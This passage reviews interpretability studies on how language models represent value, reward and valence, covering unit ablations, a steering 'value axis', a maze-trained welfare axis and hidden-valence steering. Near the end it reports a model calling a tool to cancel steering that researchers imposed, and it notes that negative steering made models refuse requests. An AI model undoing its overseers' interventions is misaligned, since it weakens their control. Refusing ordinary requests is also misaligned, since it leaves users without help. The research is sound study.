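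| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 61.6% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 75.0% | 73.4% |

Wanda is a pruning method that ranks weights by their size and the activations they act on. The next-token probe has the same design as the value probe but predicts the next token instead of success.

Removing these units damages the model more than it should if the units held only an estimate of success. An agent can lose its value head without acting any differently. A model without an estimate of success might persist with bad solutions or abandon good ones, but it should not fail nearly every problem. The units probably also carry something that later layers need for ordinary computation. A likely candidate, which Xu and colleagues raise themselves, is overlap with the units that have very large activations whatever the input. They add that probes trained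 on different responses might select different units. They found that the selected units overlap across datasets and related models, but this doesn't resolve the problem, because units with unusually large activations would probably be the same across datasets too.

A second control compared reasoning with factual recall. Removing the value units from layer 2 lowered accuracy by 38 and 40 points on two sets of mathematics problems and by 16 on science questions. On two sets of factual questions, accuracy changed by +3.6 and −3.0 points. This suggests the effect is somewhat specific to reasoning, but a solution to a mathematics problem is much longer than a factual answer such as the name of a city, so a small disturbance at each token has more chances to cause an error. The test also used layer 2, where removing the units harmed mathematics least.

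Xu and colleagues next looked for units that signal changes in value. At each paragraph break in a response, they sampled continuations to estimate the chance of success, then trained a second probe to predict how that estimate changed from one break to the next. Again, the probe needed only a small share of the units. They call the units this probe relies on dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that appear to signal a TD error. In one example, a single unit peaked when the model found the key step of a solution, and in another it dipped at a logical error.

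This experiment separates value from difficulty, because the problem stays the same while the chance of success changes. It covers only large changes, since the researchers dropped every paragraph that moved the estimate by 0.3 or less. They also used the probe to guide the model, generating four candidate paragraphs at each step and keeping the one with the highest score. Average accuracy over three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random and 67.3% for the best alternative, which used the model's own estimate of its chance of being right. The activations therefore contain useful information about individual steps, but because the search software acted on that information, the result provides little evidence about whether the model does.

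Other researchers had already used reinforcement learning to train the study's main models, versions of Qwen-2.5, by rewarding correct answers. The removal tests and the correlations for dopamine units come from these models. Value units also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which their developers had tuned to follow instructions. The results can't show whether the signal comes from learning to predict text or from the later training.

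### A direction for being on the right track

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, searched for value in Qwen3-8B without training a probe on outcomes. They built a direction from 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's turns, so that the researchers could decide when the player discovered the rule. The construction has three steps:

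1. Take the first paragraph written after the discovery, such as "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it."
2. Average the model's activations over the tokens after the dash, and subtract the average over the tokens before it.
3. Average these differences over all the conversations.

Value should rise when the text meets the rule. The researchers measure how closely the activations at each token align with the axis. On 25 rules not used to construct it, the axis separated tokens before and after the rule was met with an AUROC above 0.95. This is limited evidence that the axis tracks value, because the "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph, even in the new examples, so a direction that partly encodes position would also score well. Results on other tasks are more informative.

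On competition mathematics problems, the researchers appended the question "Do you think your answer is correct?" to the model's solutions. The activations were further along the axis when the model replied "yes" than when it replied "no". This pattern reversed when the question asked whether the answer was incorrect, which rules out the possibility that the axis merely marks agreeable words. The activations' position along the axis also fell sharply just before the model wrote phrases such as "Wait" and changed its approach.

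Steering along the direction changed the model's behaviour. Pushing the activations toward high value made the model more likely to say that a partial solution would succeed and less likely to backtrack, and pushing the other way had the opposite effects. When the question was inverted, the effect on "yes" answers reversed, as expected. In programming tasks, high-value steering produced shorter solutions with fewer comments.

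These results fit confidence as well as expected reward, and the two coincide here because each task has a single kind of success. The axis gave lower readings to code with bugs, but it separated correct code more clearly from a version in which only the variable names had been shortened to single letters. Renaming variables consistently doesn't change whether a program works, so the reading may partly reflect how familiar or tidy the code looks. A direct test would compare the reading at several points in a response with the success rate of continuations sampled from those points, which is how researchers check critics.

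The experiment on preferences distinguishes the interpretations somewhat better. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to pick one particular word from a short list, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more probable than rejected ones and involves no critic. The preferred word had the highest reading on the axis in 21% of trials before training, about the rate expected by chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. The reading also rose when the word appeared in ordinary sentences, by about 25 times as much as for words the model had not learned to prefer. Choosing a word such as "grapefruit" solves no problem, so the reading can respond to what training has rewarded. But a model trained this way also becomes more confident in its choice, which could also explain the rise.

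Using a preferred word in variable names made the model write less explanation in its code, much as steering did. But raising the axis's reading on a word in the user's list did not make the model choose that word more often. The axis seems to reflect how well the model's own output is going, and there is little evidence that the model uses it to compare options, as an agent uses action values.

Training can also shift the readings. After Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on answers to school mathematics problems, readings rose for unseen problems of that type but not for a harder set. In real user prompts, readings were high for narrow requests, such as extracting a figure into a fixed format, and low for politically sensitive questions, such as whether Taiwan is part of China. The base model, which had not undergone post-training, did not show these trends. The trends could reflect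 clear criteria for success, easier tasks or the absence of controversy. Jiang and colleagues studied mainly one small model and warn that constructing the axis another way might give a different one.

### Reward in a maze without meaning

In ordinary text, success and cheerful language go together, so a direction in a model's activations built from text can mix the two. To avoid this, *How's it going?* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models to move through a maze of emoji with no obvious emotional meaning: a ruler brought a reward, a card index brought a penalty, and a receipt marked the neutral path. Swapping which emoji brought the reward gave the same results, so the results don't depend on what the emoji mean.

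Han and colleagues extracted two vectors from the trained models, one for choices leading to the reward and another for choices leading to the penalty. The two pointed in nearly opposite directions. The penalty vector promoted words about failure and impossibility and aligned with negative emotions. Steering with it made models describe themselves negatively, doubt themselves, refuse requests and backtrack excessively, while steering with the reward vector had the opposite effects. They call the line formed by the two vectors a functional welfare axis, an estimate of how well things are going for the system relative to its goals, and do not claim that the models experience anything.

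Some of the opposition between the vectors could come from how they were calculated. Each is the average activation for one outcome minus the average for the other two, so if the three averages were equally far apart, the vectors would have a cosine of −0.5 even without a shared axis. In a forum post about the paper, also titled *How's it going?*, Han describes repeating the analysis but subtracting only the neutral path's average. Equal spacing would then give a cosine of +0.5, but the vectors still pointed in opposite directions.

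An outside replication by davidafrica, *functional-wellbeing*, is still in progress. It reports a cosine of −0.86 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, close to the original work's −0.85, and −0.54 for a 4-billion-parameter one. The −0.54 is about what the equal-spacing baseline would produce. A run with Llama-3.1-8B gave +0.09, but that model had not mastered the maze.

The best evidence that the axis tracks more than the model's confidence comes from questions in mathematics and general knowledge. Han and colleagues grouped the questions by the model's measured confidence, and within each group the axis still gave higher readings for correct answers than for incorrect ones, though easier questions within a group could account for part of the difference. The axis could still be tracking tone. The maze was neutral, but the direction that emerged from training on it lines up with emotional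 language, so the training may have connected reward to an existing contrast between good and bad.

The vectors also changed the behaviour of models that had never seen the maze, including models trained only on text. Replacing reinforcement learning with supervised training on the maze had largely the same effects. Both findings suggest that training uses an axis already in the model. It is less clear whether that axis measures value in the strict sense. When a reader of the forum post asked whether the vectors also track the total reward of a sequence of moves, Han said he did not know but expected them to separate high totals from low ones.

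### When a hidden signal changes a choice

Steering a model also changes the text it writes, so its later behaviour may simply be a response to that text. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, designed an experiment to rule this out. They built a steering direction from short passages about good and bad feelings. An unsteered model then wrote several descriptions of visits to two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They had the model process this same text again, adding the direction only at the passages about one of the zones. Then they switched the steering off and asked the model where it would like to continue.

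The text was the same in all conditions, and only the cache differed, which holds the intermediate results that a transformer stores for earlier tokens. Positive steering still made the model favour the steered zone, negative steering made it favour the other one, and stronger steering had larger effects. The pattern was robust in five of the seven models. Random directions of the same size and directions for contrasts such as indoors and outdoors had much smaller effects. When the question asked which zone to avoid, the effect reversed, so the steering had not simply made the model more likely to name the steered zone whatever the question.

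These controls rule out the wording of the text as an explanation. They also rule out problem difficulty, since there is no problem to solve. But the researchers built the direction from emotional passages and applied it themselves, and no zone ever gave a reward, so the controls do not show that the direction estimates expected reward.

The preference resembles a state value in that it attaches to places. When the same passages described visits by a person called Maya, steering on those passages shifted the model's own choice about as much as steering on its own visits did (ratios of 0.99 to 1.08 in three models). The model also expected someone who had never visited either zone to share the preference. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the steered state mainly becomes a property of the zone, available to whoever is choosing.

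They also found clear evidence that a model can contain a direction without acting on it. The direction for good and bad feelings was almost identical, with cosines close to 1, in published versions of OLMo-2-32B from successive stages of training. Yet in the pretrained version, before any fine-tuning, steering along it had almost no effect on the choice between zones. The effect was small after supervised fine-tuning, grew mainly during DPO, which trains the model on preferences, and shrank slightly during later reinforcement learning. A probe for valence would presumably have worked at every stage, even when the direction had little effect on choices.

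In a last experiment, the final version of OLMo-2-32B could call a tool to cancel steering that the researchers had imposed. It did so on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, compared with 4–5% under positive steering and 7% under steering in random directions. When given another tool that applied strong positive steering, it used the tool at the first opportunity in 13.5% of conversations, not significantly more than the 10% without prior steering.
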